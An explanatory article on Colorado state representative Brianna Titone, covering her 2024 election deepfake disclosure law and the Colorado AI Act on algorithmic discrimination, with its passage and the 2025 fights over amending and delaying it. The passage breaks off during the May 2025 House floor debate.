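# Brianna Titone and the Colorado AI Act

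## Titone's career and her 2024 law on election deepfakes

Brianna Titone is a Democratic member of the Colorado House of Representatives from Arvada, a suburb of Denver. She was a lead House sponsor of Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, which the state enacted in May 2024 to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Legislators delayed the Act in 2025, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect and replaced it with a law that applies from January 1, 2027. In the 2024 session Titone also carried a much narrower AI bill, on deepfakes of political candidates. It took effect five weeks after the governor signed it, and by 2026 the state was trying to enforce it.

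### Career

Titone earned bachelor's degrees in geology and physics at the State University of New York at New Paltz, a master's in geochemistry at Stony Brook University and a second master's, in information and communications technology, at the University of Denver. Before running for office, she worked as a geologist, a mining consultant and a software developer. In 2018 she won House District 27, previously a Republican seat, by 439 votes out of 49,475. She held it in 2020 with 48.7 percent of the vote in a three-way race, and won again in 2022 and 2024. House Democrats chose her as their caucus chair in November 2022.

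She has served on the Joint Technology Committee, a panel of legislators from both chambers that oversees the state government's information technology. She was also a lead sponsor of two "right to repair" laws, one on farm machinery in 2023 and one on digital electronics in 2024. They require manufacturers to give owners and independent repair shops the parts, tools and manuals they need to fix a product.

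Colorado limits representatives to four consecutive two-year terms, and Titone is finishing her fourth. She entered the race for state treasurer in February 2025. Her campaign ended in March 2026 at the Democratic state assembly, where party delegates vote candidates onto the primary ballot and State Senator Jeff Bridges won the only place. Voters have since elected Danielle Varda to Titone's House seat. Titone will leave the legislature in January 2027, the same month the replacement for her best-known law begins to apply.

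### How a bill becomes law in Colorado

Much of the later fight over the AI Act depended on the legislative calendar and on who was in charge of a bill. Each bill has one or more prime sponsors in each chamber, the legislators who present it, defend it and negotiate its amendments. Other legislators can add their names in support without doing that work. A committee first hears testimony and can amend the bill, reject it or send it on. The whole chamber then debates the bill and can amend it at second reading, before taking a final recorded vote at third reading. The bill goes through the same steps in the other chamber. If that chamber changes the text, the first chamber has to either accept the changes and pass the bill again or negotiate. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

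The state constitution caps the regular session at 120 days, from January to early May, and a bill that has not passed by the last day fails. For the rest of the year, legislators can meet only in special sessions. The governor usually calls these sessions and names the subjects they may take up.

The deepfake bill, House Bill 24-1147, became law with little trouble. Its prime sponsors were Titone and Junie Joseph in the House and Chris Hansen and Janet Buckner in the Senate, all Democrats. According to Plural Policy's *Candidate Election Deepfake Disclosures* (2024), the bill was introduced on January 29, had its second and third readings in the House on March 8 and March 11, and passed the Senate with amendments on April 24. The House accepted those amendments on April 30, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 24.

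### What House Bill 24-1147 requires

A deepfake, in ordinary use, is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024), defines it as image, audio, video or multimedia content that meets two conditions. Generative AI must have substantially created or modified the content, enough to change what a reasonable person would take from it. The content must also falsely appear authentic and show someone saying or doing something they did not say or do. The definition excludes light retouching with an AI tool and false claims in plain text.

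The duty to disclose applies to any person who distributes such a communication, not only to campaigns, but it has limits:

- The communication must concern a candidate. Sitting officeholders count as candidates, and so do people running for federal office in Colorado.
- The audience must include voters who will fill that office.
- The distribution must fall within 60 days before a primary election or 90 days before a general election.
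- The distributor must know that the depiction is false, or recklessly disregard the fact.

Within those limits, the act prohibits the deepfake unless it carries a notice telling the audience that someone edited the item and that what the person seems to say or do in it "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The required wording includes neither "artificial intelligence" nor "deepfake". The bill as introduced called for a notice with the word "deepfake", but the House committee struck that wording through the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment*.

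The law requires an on-screen notice to be at least as large as the largest other text. In audio, a speaker must read the notice at the beginning and the end, at the same speed and volume as most of the recording, and repeat it at least once a minute if the recording is longer than two minutes. The file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with it) must also contain the notice, the date and time the deepfake was created, and the name of the tool that created it.

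The law has many exemptions, so it applies mostly to the person or group that puts out a deepfake. It does not cover satire, parody, or impersonations that depend on a performer's own voice or body. News programs may show a deepfake if they make clear that its authenticity is in question, and newspapers and news websites may publish one if they state that it does not accurately represent the candidate. The law also exempts broadcasters that air a deepfake as a paid advertisement, the companies whose tools made it, and online platforms for what their users post.

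Anyone who believes a violation has occurred can complain to the secretary of state, Colorado's chief election official. A hearing officer who finds a violation must impose a penalty of at least $100 if nobody spent money promoting the deepfake, and otherwise at least 10 percent of the amount spent. The officer can impose a larger penalty depending on how widely the message spread. Candidates can also go to court themselves to seek an order stopping the distribution, compensatory and punitive damages, and legal fees. In court, the candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

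Once officials decide that a complaint to the secretary of state alleges a potential violation, they presume that generative AI made the item unless the accused party offers substantial evidence of how it was made, under a rule in the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Complaints filed under section 1-45-111.7, C.R.S* (2025). The act does not cover fakes made with conventional editing software, so without this presumption the accused party could deny having used AI and leave the state to prove otherwise.

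### Titone's reasons and the free-speech objection

The bill was a priority of Jena Griswold, then secretary of state. In the Colorado Secretary of State's announcement, *Secretary of State Jena Griswold Leads Bill on AI Transparency and Enforcement* (2024), Titone said voters had to be able to "make decisions based on facts" and not on manipulative advertisements. She made a similar argument on the House floor, saying that voters must judge candidates by "the actual words they say", as Wilson reported in *Colorado lawmakers approve bill to require disclosures on AI-generated campaign material*. The sponsors had a recent example in a robocall that a Democratic operative had sent to New Hampshire voters shortly before the state's presidential primary that winter. The call used a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote, and the operative said the fake took about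 30 minutes to make.

The House committee approved the bill 8 to 3 on February 26, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Candidate Election Deepfake Disclosures* (2024). The full House passed it 42 to 18, mostly along party lines, and the Senate passed it 24 to 10. LegiScan's *Candidate Election Deepfake Disclosures* (2024) records a final House vote of 43 to 19 and lists 33 sponsors, all Democrats.

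House Republicans warned that the bill would make the secretary of state an "arbiter of truth", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Colorado Cracks Down on AI Deceptions in Campaign Ads* (2024). The worry has some substance, because the First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, and the secretary is an elected partisan whose staff would decide which complaints about campaign messages to pursue in the weeks before an election.

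Titone does not seem to have answered the Republicans directly, but she did explain how free-speech law had shaped the bill. In Westword's *Are Colorado Legislators Doing Enough to Address AI Deepfakes?*, published while the bill was waiting for the Senate, she said the sponsors had kept the language narrow because courts treat political speech differently. The text is narrow in that a labeled deepfake stays legal, the labeling duty applies only for a set period before each election, and an honest mistake is not a violation. The summary of the original bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB24-1147* (2024), tied the candidate's burden of proof to court decisions on free speech. This does not fully answer the Republican objection, because even under a narrow law an official has to decide whether a given video is a deceptive fake or a joke.

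Other witnesses had more practical complaints. Justin Sasso of the Colorado Broadcasters Association told the House committee that stations could not detect manipulated content or falsified metadata, and wanted the advertiser to be liable. The final exemptions largely met that request. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred the term "synthetic media", which other states were using and which would have covered any digitally manipulated campaign content, whether or not AI had made it. The sponsors kept the bill to generative AI. Andrew Brandt, a cybercrime investigator who supported the bill, thought it did too little because it protected candidates but left everyone else exposed to AI-generated fraud.

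Titone did not claim much for the law. She told Westword that she was "still worried about what we can't stop", and mentioned social media, which federal law treats differently and where altered copies of a viral clip slip past moderators. She said the bill would stop only "honest actors", much as a locked car door does. She was targeting the ads that campaigns and outside groups buy to mislead voters. The act is somewhat broader, since its $100 minimum penalty applies to messages that nobody paid to promote, and the first case to test the act concerned a video posted on social media accounts.

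### The first case, and a ruling in Montana

In September 2024 Attorney General Phil Weiser issued a public advisory to explain the new law and help voters tell AI-made content from real content, the Kiowa County Press reported. The first complaint filed within the legal time limit came almost two years later, from State Senator Cathy Kipp, a Fort Collins Democrat running for reelection.

Kipp's complaint was against the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Institute opposed Proposition NN, a measure Kipp had helped put on the ballot that would let the state keep more tax revenue and spend it on schools. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state's deepfake disclosure law* described a 45-second video in which an AI-generated Kipp, working as a grocery clerk, refuses to give a customer change and says harshly that management is keeping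 it to fund education. A small line of text shown for about three seconds reads, "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" Kipp filed the complaint on August 5, 2026, exactly 90 days before the general election, and the video was still online nearly three weeks later.

The label plainly did not meet the act's requirements as written, because it lacked the required wording and was far smaller than the slogan about tax refunds that filled the screen. The secretary of state's Elections Division took up the case in September and argued that the Institute had broken the law. Hearing officer Macon Cowles dismissed the case in November. According to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026), Cowles agreed that the disclaimer was deficient but found that the video was satire or parody, to which the disclosure rules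 do not apply. The act defines neither term. The division had argued that the video was straightforward political advocacy and did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. The Institute's lawyer, David Lane, replied that no reasonable person would believe the scene. Kipp cannot refile the complaint. Two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review.

The dismissal partly supports and partly weakens the "arbiter of truth" objection. A state office pursued a critic of a Democratic senator through the last weeks of a campaign over a video that turned out to be lawful, but the critic won on an exemption that the sponsors had written into the bill. The result could hinder Titone's aim of labeling deceptive advertisements. If a sufficiently absurd setting makes an attack advertisement satire, a campaign can fabricate an opponent's words and leave off the label. How far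 the exemption extends will depend on later cases, since Cowles was ruling on one rather broad joke.

A similar dispute in Montana reached a federal court. The political committee Accountability in State Government sued after state officials accepted three complaints against it over mailers with AI-made images. The state's commissioner of political practices later conceded that the mailers were satire and that the complaints would be dismissed, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, by the committee's own lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The constitutional question remained, and in September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's restrictions likely violate the First Amendment, as Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*.

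That ruling does not bind judges in Colorado, and the two laws differ. Montana's required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), while Colorado's also applies to flattering fakes. But both laws rely on disclosure, a milder form of regulation that Titone and her colleagues chose with the First Amendment in mind. By June 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, and 28 of them relied on disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label.

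## What the 2024 Colorado AI Act required and how it passed

The Colorado AI Act would have gone much further than House Bill 24-1147, which requires a label on a false image, by regulating how companies build, test and use their software. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, developed the AI bill and had it well on its way through the Senate before Titone or any other House member signed on.

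### Which systems and decisions the Act covered

As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A system is "high-risk" if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms.

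The phrase "substantial factor" mattered most for decisions that a person formally makes. An AI output counted if it assisted in the decision and was capable of changing the result. A score that a manager reads before choosing would meet that test, so a company could not avoid the Act just by having a human sign off. The Act excluded systems intended for a narrow procedural task. It also excluded many ordinary tools, including calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters, unless a company used them as a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

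The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. Protected characteristics included age, race, sex, disability, religion, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. Differential treatment is treating someone worse because of the characteristic. Differential impact is broader and includes cases where a rule that looks neutral hurts one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. The word "unlawful" ties both to existing law. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the word as a possible sign that Rodriguez meant to confirm that civil rights law applies to AI, not to expand that law.

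### What developers and deployers had to do

The Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, from February 1, 2026, to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Rice and colleagues concluded that a company probably would not be liable merely because its system had discriminated. Enforcers would weigh the circumstances and industry standards to judge whether the company had used reasonable care.

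Developers had to give deployers documentation covering:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the type of data used to train it, in summary
- its known limitations, including foreseeable risks of discrimination
- how the developer had tested it and tried to reduce those risks
- how people should use and monitor it

They also had to post a public summary of the high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risks.

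The Act required a deployer to have a risk management program, which it measured against published standards such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment for each system, or for a comparable set of systems, and repeat it at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data, performance and monitoring, and analyze whether it posed a risk of discrimination. The Act did not require a particular statistical test or an outside audit. Rice and colleagues noted that New York City's law on hiring software had drawn criticism for mandating poorly developed metrics. They also noted that civil society groups feared Colorado's flexibility would let companies declare their own systems fair.

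Before using a high-risk system to help make a decision about someone, the deployer had to notify that person and describe the system in plain language. If the decision went against the person, the deployer also had to state the main reasons, let the person correct wrong personal data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A separate and much broader rule required companies to tell people when they were dealing with any AI system meant to interact with consumers, unless that was obvious.

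Deployers had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their system had caused algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to warn the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of learning, through their own testing, that a system had discriminated or probably had, or of receiving a credible report of discrimination from a deployer. Companies objected that developers could not easily detect what their customers' systems were doing.

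### Presumptions, exemptions and penalties

A company that met all these specific duties, and any rules the attorney general added, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general would have had to overcome with evidence in a lawsuit. The Act also gave companies a defense if they had found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

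Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on the developer's own assessment. They still had to use reasonable care, give notice and reasons, and offer an appeal. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms and outside consumer data counted as fully compliant, as did banks and credit unions that regulators examined under equivalent rules. Other exemptions covered certain federally approved systems, some health-care recommendations that a provider had to act on, and much federal contract work, except for systems used to make decisions about employment or housing. No company had to disclose a trade secret, but a deployer that withheld information had to tell the consumer and give a basis for withholding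 it.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. It made each violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### How the Act would have treated a rejected job applicant

Suppose a Denver retailer with 400 employees buys a system that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and its recruiters read only those above 70. The developer trained the system on past hires, most of them young, and it gives lower scores to applicants with long work histories. A 52-year-old applicant scores 58 and is rejected.

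The score is a substantial factor because it kept the application from reaching the recruiters. Before the retailer used the system, the developer would have had to summarize the training data and disclose any foreseeable risk of age discrimination. The retailer would have had to examine that risk in its impact assessment, record how it had addressed the risk, and tell applicants that it would use the system to help decide on their applications.

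After the rejection, the retailer would have had to tell the applicant how much the score contributed to the decision, what type of data the system used and where it came from. If the software had misread a date or missed a qualification, she could have corrected the error. If her data was accurate but the system penalized long careers, she would have had to appeal instead. The Act set no deadline for appeals and no standard for the human reviewer to apply.

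She would also have seen only her own result. The retailer, which had to check for discrimination every year, would have been able to see a pattern of rejecting older applicants. If it found the pattern, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. If it also sent the developer a credible report, the developer had to warn every other employer it knew was using the system.

The attorney general could have demanded the retailer's impact assessment and the developer's documentation, then sued either company or both. The Act did not require the office to take up individual complaints, and the applicant could not have sued under the Act herself. She could still have brought an age discrimination claim under existing law, where the Act's presumption of reasonable care would not have protected the retailer. The explanation she had received might have helped her with that claim, since many rejected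 applicants never learn that software screened them out.

### Titone's case for the law

Titone warned in Michigan Public's *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* that people's insurance, the rate they pay, and whether an employer hires or fires them "could be up to an AI algorithm". As an example of bias, she described a system that gives candidates an advantage "if your name is Jared and you played lacrosse".

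The example suits this law because neither a first name nor a sport is a protected characteristic, but both can stand in for sex, race or family background. A system can learn the pattern from old hiring records without anyone intending it. A law limited to deliberate discrimination would probably not cover such cases, but the Act also covered unlawful impact, which gave the attorney general a way to pursue them.

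Titone was less accurate about what a person could do about an unfair decision. She said that someone fired by an AI process could "find a resolution through the attorney general's office" and have someone check whether the system had been biased. The Act allowed the office to do this, but the only review it guaranteed to an individual was an appeal to the company that had made the decision. Her insurance example was also a poor fit, because the Act deferred to a separate law that already governed insurers' algorithms.

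Titone accepted that the bill was unfinished. The Sum & Substance, a Colorado business news site, quoted her as saying it was "difficult to make a perfect policy" when AI kept changing and there was no other policy to compare it with. The European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act two months earlier, though TechNet's Ruthie Barko pointed out that the two laws defined high-risk AI differently. Titone was counting on the attorney general's rules to fill in the details before the Act took effect, but the Act allowed the office to write rules and did not require it to.

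She also responded to the criticism that Colorado was moving too early. The state had passed right-to-repair laws before the federal government acted, she said, and the federal government was now looking at a national model that followed Colorado's. She expected AI regulation to develop the same way, with a state going first and Congress then having an example it might learn from.

### From April 10 to May 8, 2024

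Rodriguez had worked on the text with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who had brought legislators from several states together in 2023 to draft AI rules. The two sponsored very similar bills in their states, hoping that others would copy them and companies would face the same rules in every state. Rodriguez introduced the Colorado bill on April 10, with less than a month left in the session.

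Rodriguez was still the bill's only sponsor at its first hearing, on April 24, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. He brought an amendment that replaced the entire bill, largely to match changes in Connecticut. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) counted a material increase in the risk of unlawful treatment or impact as algorithmic discrimination, while the signed Act counts only treatment or impact that actually results. The April version also set duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and required them to mark AI-generated images and video, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill*. Rodriguez cut both provisions before the final vote.

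Every witness that day except a group of students wanted the committee to amend or reject the bill. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the governor's technology office suggested a task force instead. Rodriguez replied that the long period for writing rules would serve the same purpose without delaying the law. The committee approved the bill 3 to 2 on party lines.

As late as April 30, a Senate calendar published by Colorado Capitol Watch (2024) listed no representative on the bill. The Senate passed it 23 to 11 on May 3, and it reached the House the same day with Titone and Manny Rutinel, a Commerce City Democrat, as prime sponsors. Titone chaired the Joint Technology Committee at the time.

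They presented it together to a House committee the next evening, Saturday. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024), Titone explained one amendment, which the committee adopted without objection. Rutinel, who sat on the committee, formally moved both amendments and explained the other, which passed 10 to 1. Of the 17 witnesses, only one supported the bill as it stood. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce both opposed it, for nearly opposite reasons. The committee voted 7 to 4 to advance the bill.

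On May 7, while the House was debating the bill, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont said he would veto Maroney's version. That ended the plan for two states to act together, but Rodriguez went on alone rather than drop the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that the House passed the bill 41 to 22 on May 8, the last day of the session. The Senate accepted the House's changes and passed the bill again, 28 to 7. Two other House votes that day, 54 to 9 and 51 to 13, were on a late amendment.

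The vote followed party lines less closely than the vote on the deepfake bill had. In the House, two Republicans voted yes, and six Democrats, some moderates and some civil rights advocates, voted no. In the Senate, six Republicans and one Democrat opposed the final version.

The House spent six days on the bill, which the Senate had already rewritten once. In a letter to Polis, the Colorado Technology Association called the process "rushed" and said companies had had little chance to test the requirements. It also objected that consumers could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse", even with no sign of discrimination, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. The association read the text correctly, but applicants would rarely have evidence of discrimination before appealing, so a narrower right might have been of little use.

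### Polis's signing statement

Polis, who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed the bill on May 17 and attached a letter saying he did so "with reservations". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the law, quotes the letter at length in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* and compares it to a veto message. Polis objected to a "complex compliance regime" for everyone who develops or deploys AI and worried about its effect on a growing industry. He wrote that the bill's guardrails, limits and long lead time were enough for him to sign it.

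Polis's more fundamental objection was that laws against discrimination usually target intentional conduct, while the Act regulated the results of AI "regardless of intent". He urged legislators to reconsider that approach before the Act took effect. He overstated the difference, because federal employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and the Act covered only impacts that were already illegal. The change he wanted would also have removed much of the protection against Titone's "Jared" problem.

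Polis preferred a single federal law that would preempt state rules, so that companies would not face different duties in each state. He asked industry and other interested groups to "fine tune the provisions" before 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. If Congress did not act, he wanted the legislature to amend the Act, with help from a task force that a companion bill had set up. By that summer he was also asking for rules focused on software developers rather than on small companies that use their products.

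Titone seems to have made no direct public reply to the governor's reservations. Her statement in Manny for Colorado's June 4 press release, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), does not mention them. She said the law would build trust and let the technology "grow sustainably" by reducing the harm that badly made systems do to the whole industry. Polis treated regulation mainly as a cost to Colorado companies, while Titone thought careful developers could benefit from it. Neither could point to results from a comparable state law, because no state had one in force.

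### The criticism that the Act was too weak

Labor and consumer advocates thought the Act required too little of companies. At the April hearing, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO objected that it relied on companies to report their own failings and then presumed they had been careful. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Michigan Public that unions and civil society groups doubted it had "enough teeth" to change what companies did. He was particularly concerned that it gave individuals no right to sue.

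The lack of a private right of action weakened the law because enforcement depended on the budget and priorities of one elected official, whose office would have had to oversee employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals across the state. That office had itself testified that the bill might contain too few guardrails. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports called the bill a step in the right direction but said the state would have to enforce it aggressively. But a right to sue would have added to the legal risk that already worried Polis and the technology companies, and the bill had passed the House with only eight votes more than it needed.

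Scherer told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were "very weak" and the small-business exemption too broad, but that the bill was about as good as he could have hoped for, given that it originated in model legislation written by a human resources software company. The company, Workday, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Forseth, who had testified against the bill on May 4, praised it a month later in the same press release as Titone.

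## The 2025 attempts to amend and delay the Act

On June 13, 2024, nine days after Titone and Forseth praised the Act, Governor Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, the senator who had written it, published an open letter pledging to revise it before it took effect in 2026 (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). Titone did not sign the letter. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that about 200 technology executives and investors had written to Polis to complain. The three officials raised the companies' concern that a broad definition of AI and a duty to disclose risks in advance could reduce jobs and investment in Colorado.

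They said they would limit the Act to the highest-risk systems and concentrate on developers, sparing smaller companies that only use AI inside software they buy. They wanted the attorney general to investigate after the fact instead of having companies report in advance. They were also open to delaying the law so that it would match other states' rules.

The Act let people appeal an adverse decision to the company that made it. In their most drastic proposal, the officials wanted "appeal" to mean asking the attorney general to investigate suspected discrimination. The rejected applicant in the Denver example could then have filed a complaint, but the retailer would not have had to reconsider her application.

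Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the Sun that the changes would "completely neuter the law". He also objected that the officials had proposed them before the first meeting of a new task force that included seats for labor and consumer groups. Dan Caruso, a venture capitalist who had signed the executives' letter, warned that a grocery store could face reporting duties because its cash registers used AI. He was probably wrong about that, since adding up groceries was not one of the consequential decisions the Act covered. But he said investors and technology companies had contacted him in confusion as soon as the bill became law, and such uncertainty can put off investors whether or not the law would apply to them.

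### The task force

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) had created the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force through House Bill 24-1468 to recommend protections for consumers and workers. Rodriguez chaired it and Titone was vice chair. Its 26 members included two Republican legislators, Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Ron Weinberg. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association represented business. Scherer, Forseth, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum were also members.

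The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025, and the two sides wanted opposite changes to the law. In *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, Champoux (2024) asked on behalf of the three business groups for narrower definitions, a chance to fix violations, and an end to mandatory self-reporting. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, offered a rewritten Act, which the Colorado General Assembly posted online. The rewrite would have covered only systems that a developer had specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions. A developer could then have argued that its software only ranked job applicants and left the decision to recruiters.

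The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado thought the Act was already too weak. Its *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) criticized the presumption that compliant companies had used reasonable care, the defense for companies that fixed their own violations, and "loopholes in definitions".

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations*, published in February 2025, mentions a few "relatively minor" changes that everyone seemed to accept, but gives no examples. Members thought that with more time they could agree on the list of exemptions, the documents developers had to give deployers, the timing of impact assessments, and a clearer definition of consequential decisions. Other questions depended on each other. For instance, members could not easily settle what counted as algorithmic discrimination while they disagreed about what companies had to do to prevent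 it.

They made no substantive recommendations on the most contentious issues, which included:

- how much an AI output must influence a decision before the Act applies
- whether developers and deployers should have a duty of care at all
- whether to change the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees
- whether companies should get a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general acts
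- what companies can withhold as trade secrets
- the consumer's right to appeal
- the scope of the attorney general's rules, and possibly the law's start date

These points would largely determine how strong the Act was. The newsletter Byte Back reported that members were still divided into a public-interest group and an industry group at the final hearing, and that even their discussion of possible compromises showed how much they disagreed.

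### Senate Bill 25-318

Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the Act on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended, with Titone as its House sponsor. According to a Colorado General Assembly summary, some duties would have applied only when an AI system made a consequential decision or was the "principal basis" for one. This was a stricter test than the Act's "substantial factor". The Denver retailer's score would probably still have met that test for applicants whom recruiters never saw. But if recruiters read every application and treated the score as one consideration among several, the retailer could have argued that those duties did not apply.

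The bill would also have excused employers below a certain size from some requirements if they used AI only for recruiting and hiring and made specified disclosures. It would have barred the attorney general from enforcing the law until January 1, 2027, which was 11 months after the Act's original start date.

In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025), who would have had to enforce the law, called the bill "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it in the time left. He wanted developers to carry out impact assessments and suggested that deployers might only have to disclose that they were using AI. He argued that deployers include many kinds of organizations that were unprepared for such assessments, and that policing them all would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office. He also wanted to exempt startups,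 including companies up to five years old with no more than $10 million in capital and $5 million in revenue.

Weiser's plan would have spared many small organizations, but a developer does not always know how its customers use a system. A developer's assessment alone could miss, for instance, how the Denver retailer's cutoff score affected older applicants.

TechNet wanted a narrower right to appeal, so that companies would not have to respond in depth to every complaint. It also wanted clearer definitions of consequential decisions and of the conditions that would protect a company from liability. Rodriguez's bill gave companies seven days to fix violations, and TechNet wanted more time, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). Representative William Lindstedt later told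 the House that school districts and universities also had concerns. Rodriguez had also negotiated with consumer advocates, but they and the businesses could not agree on the bill.

On May 5, Rodriguez asked a Senate committee to reject his own bill. He was frustrated that the two sides had not reached a consensus and chose to let the Act take effect as written on February 1, 2026. May 5 was the last day legislators could introduce a new bill and still pass it.

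Polis and Weiser responded within hours. With U.S. Senator Michael Bennet, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, they wrote to legislators that "more time is needed" to make the law "effective and implementable", as the Kiowa County Press (2025) reported. They asked for a delay until January 2027. Bennet and Weiser were both running to succeed Polis as governor.

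### The night of May 6

It was too late to introduce a new bill, so supporters of a delay tried to add it to Senate Bill 25-322, which was already moving through the legislature. That bill dealt with what happens when the attorney general sues for the state and the other side demands documents. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-322 Fiscal Note* (2025), the attorney general would not have counted as controlling records held by other government bodies. Titone apparently had no objection to that, since the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) shows that she moved to send the bill from the Finance Committee to the full House at 4:28 that afternoon. Lindstedt, a Democrat from Broomfield who also sat on the committee, voted for it.

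The House had to give the bill preliminary approval by midnight to leave time for a final vote on the last day of the session. At about 10:20 p.m., Majority Leader Monica Duran got permission to limit debate to an hour. Lindstedt then proposed delaying the main duties of developers and deployers until January 1, 2027 (*House Floor Amendment*). Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) attributes the amendment to Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, but the official text has Lindstedt's name on it. Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025) also reports that Lindstedt introduced it and Bird spoke in support.

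Lindstedt's amendment would have delayed the Act, but companies would still have had to start telling consumers on February 1, 2026, that they were dealing with an AI system. It also added a requirement to disclose when the system was the principal basis for a consequential decision.

Lindstedt told the House that "cooler heads must prevail". He said legislators had failed to get the rules right that year and needed a delay "so people don't lose their jobs". He also said he did not want to be back later in the year having the same discussion.

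Titone answered that the companies had already had plenty of time to work out how to comply. She said that if legislators kept giving them more, "they're going to try to repeal the law because there's a lot of profits" in doing so. She complained that AI companies had started calling legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez killed his bill. She thought keeping the February date would make everyone work harder on a compromise before the next session, and she suggested that the task force start meeting again.

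The legislature did repeal the Act a year later, although it passed a replacement at the same time. But Titone cannot have objected only to the January 2027 date, because the bill she had sponsored with Rodriguez used the same date for enforcement. That bill would also have made changes to the Act that the two had negotiated. Lindstedt's amendment postponed the deadline and left nearly all of those changes for later.

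Titone proposed an alternative start date of April 14, 2026, about a month before the end of the next session. Legislators would have had to finish their changes early or let the Act take effect. The House rejected the date, but her ally Yara Zokaie, a Fort Collins Democrat, won an amendment giving the bill a petition clause, which allows voters to challenge a new law by referendum.

After 11:30, the House approved the amended bill by voice vote. The chamber sits as a "committee of the whole" during second reading, so members still had to adopt that committee's report, which they could also amend. Duran moved to cut off amendments and go straight to a vote. The motion failed 30 to 34, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025).

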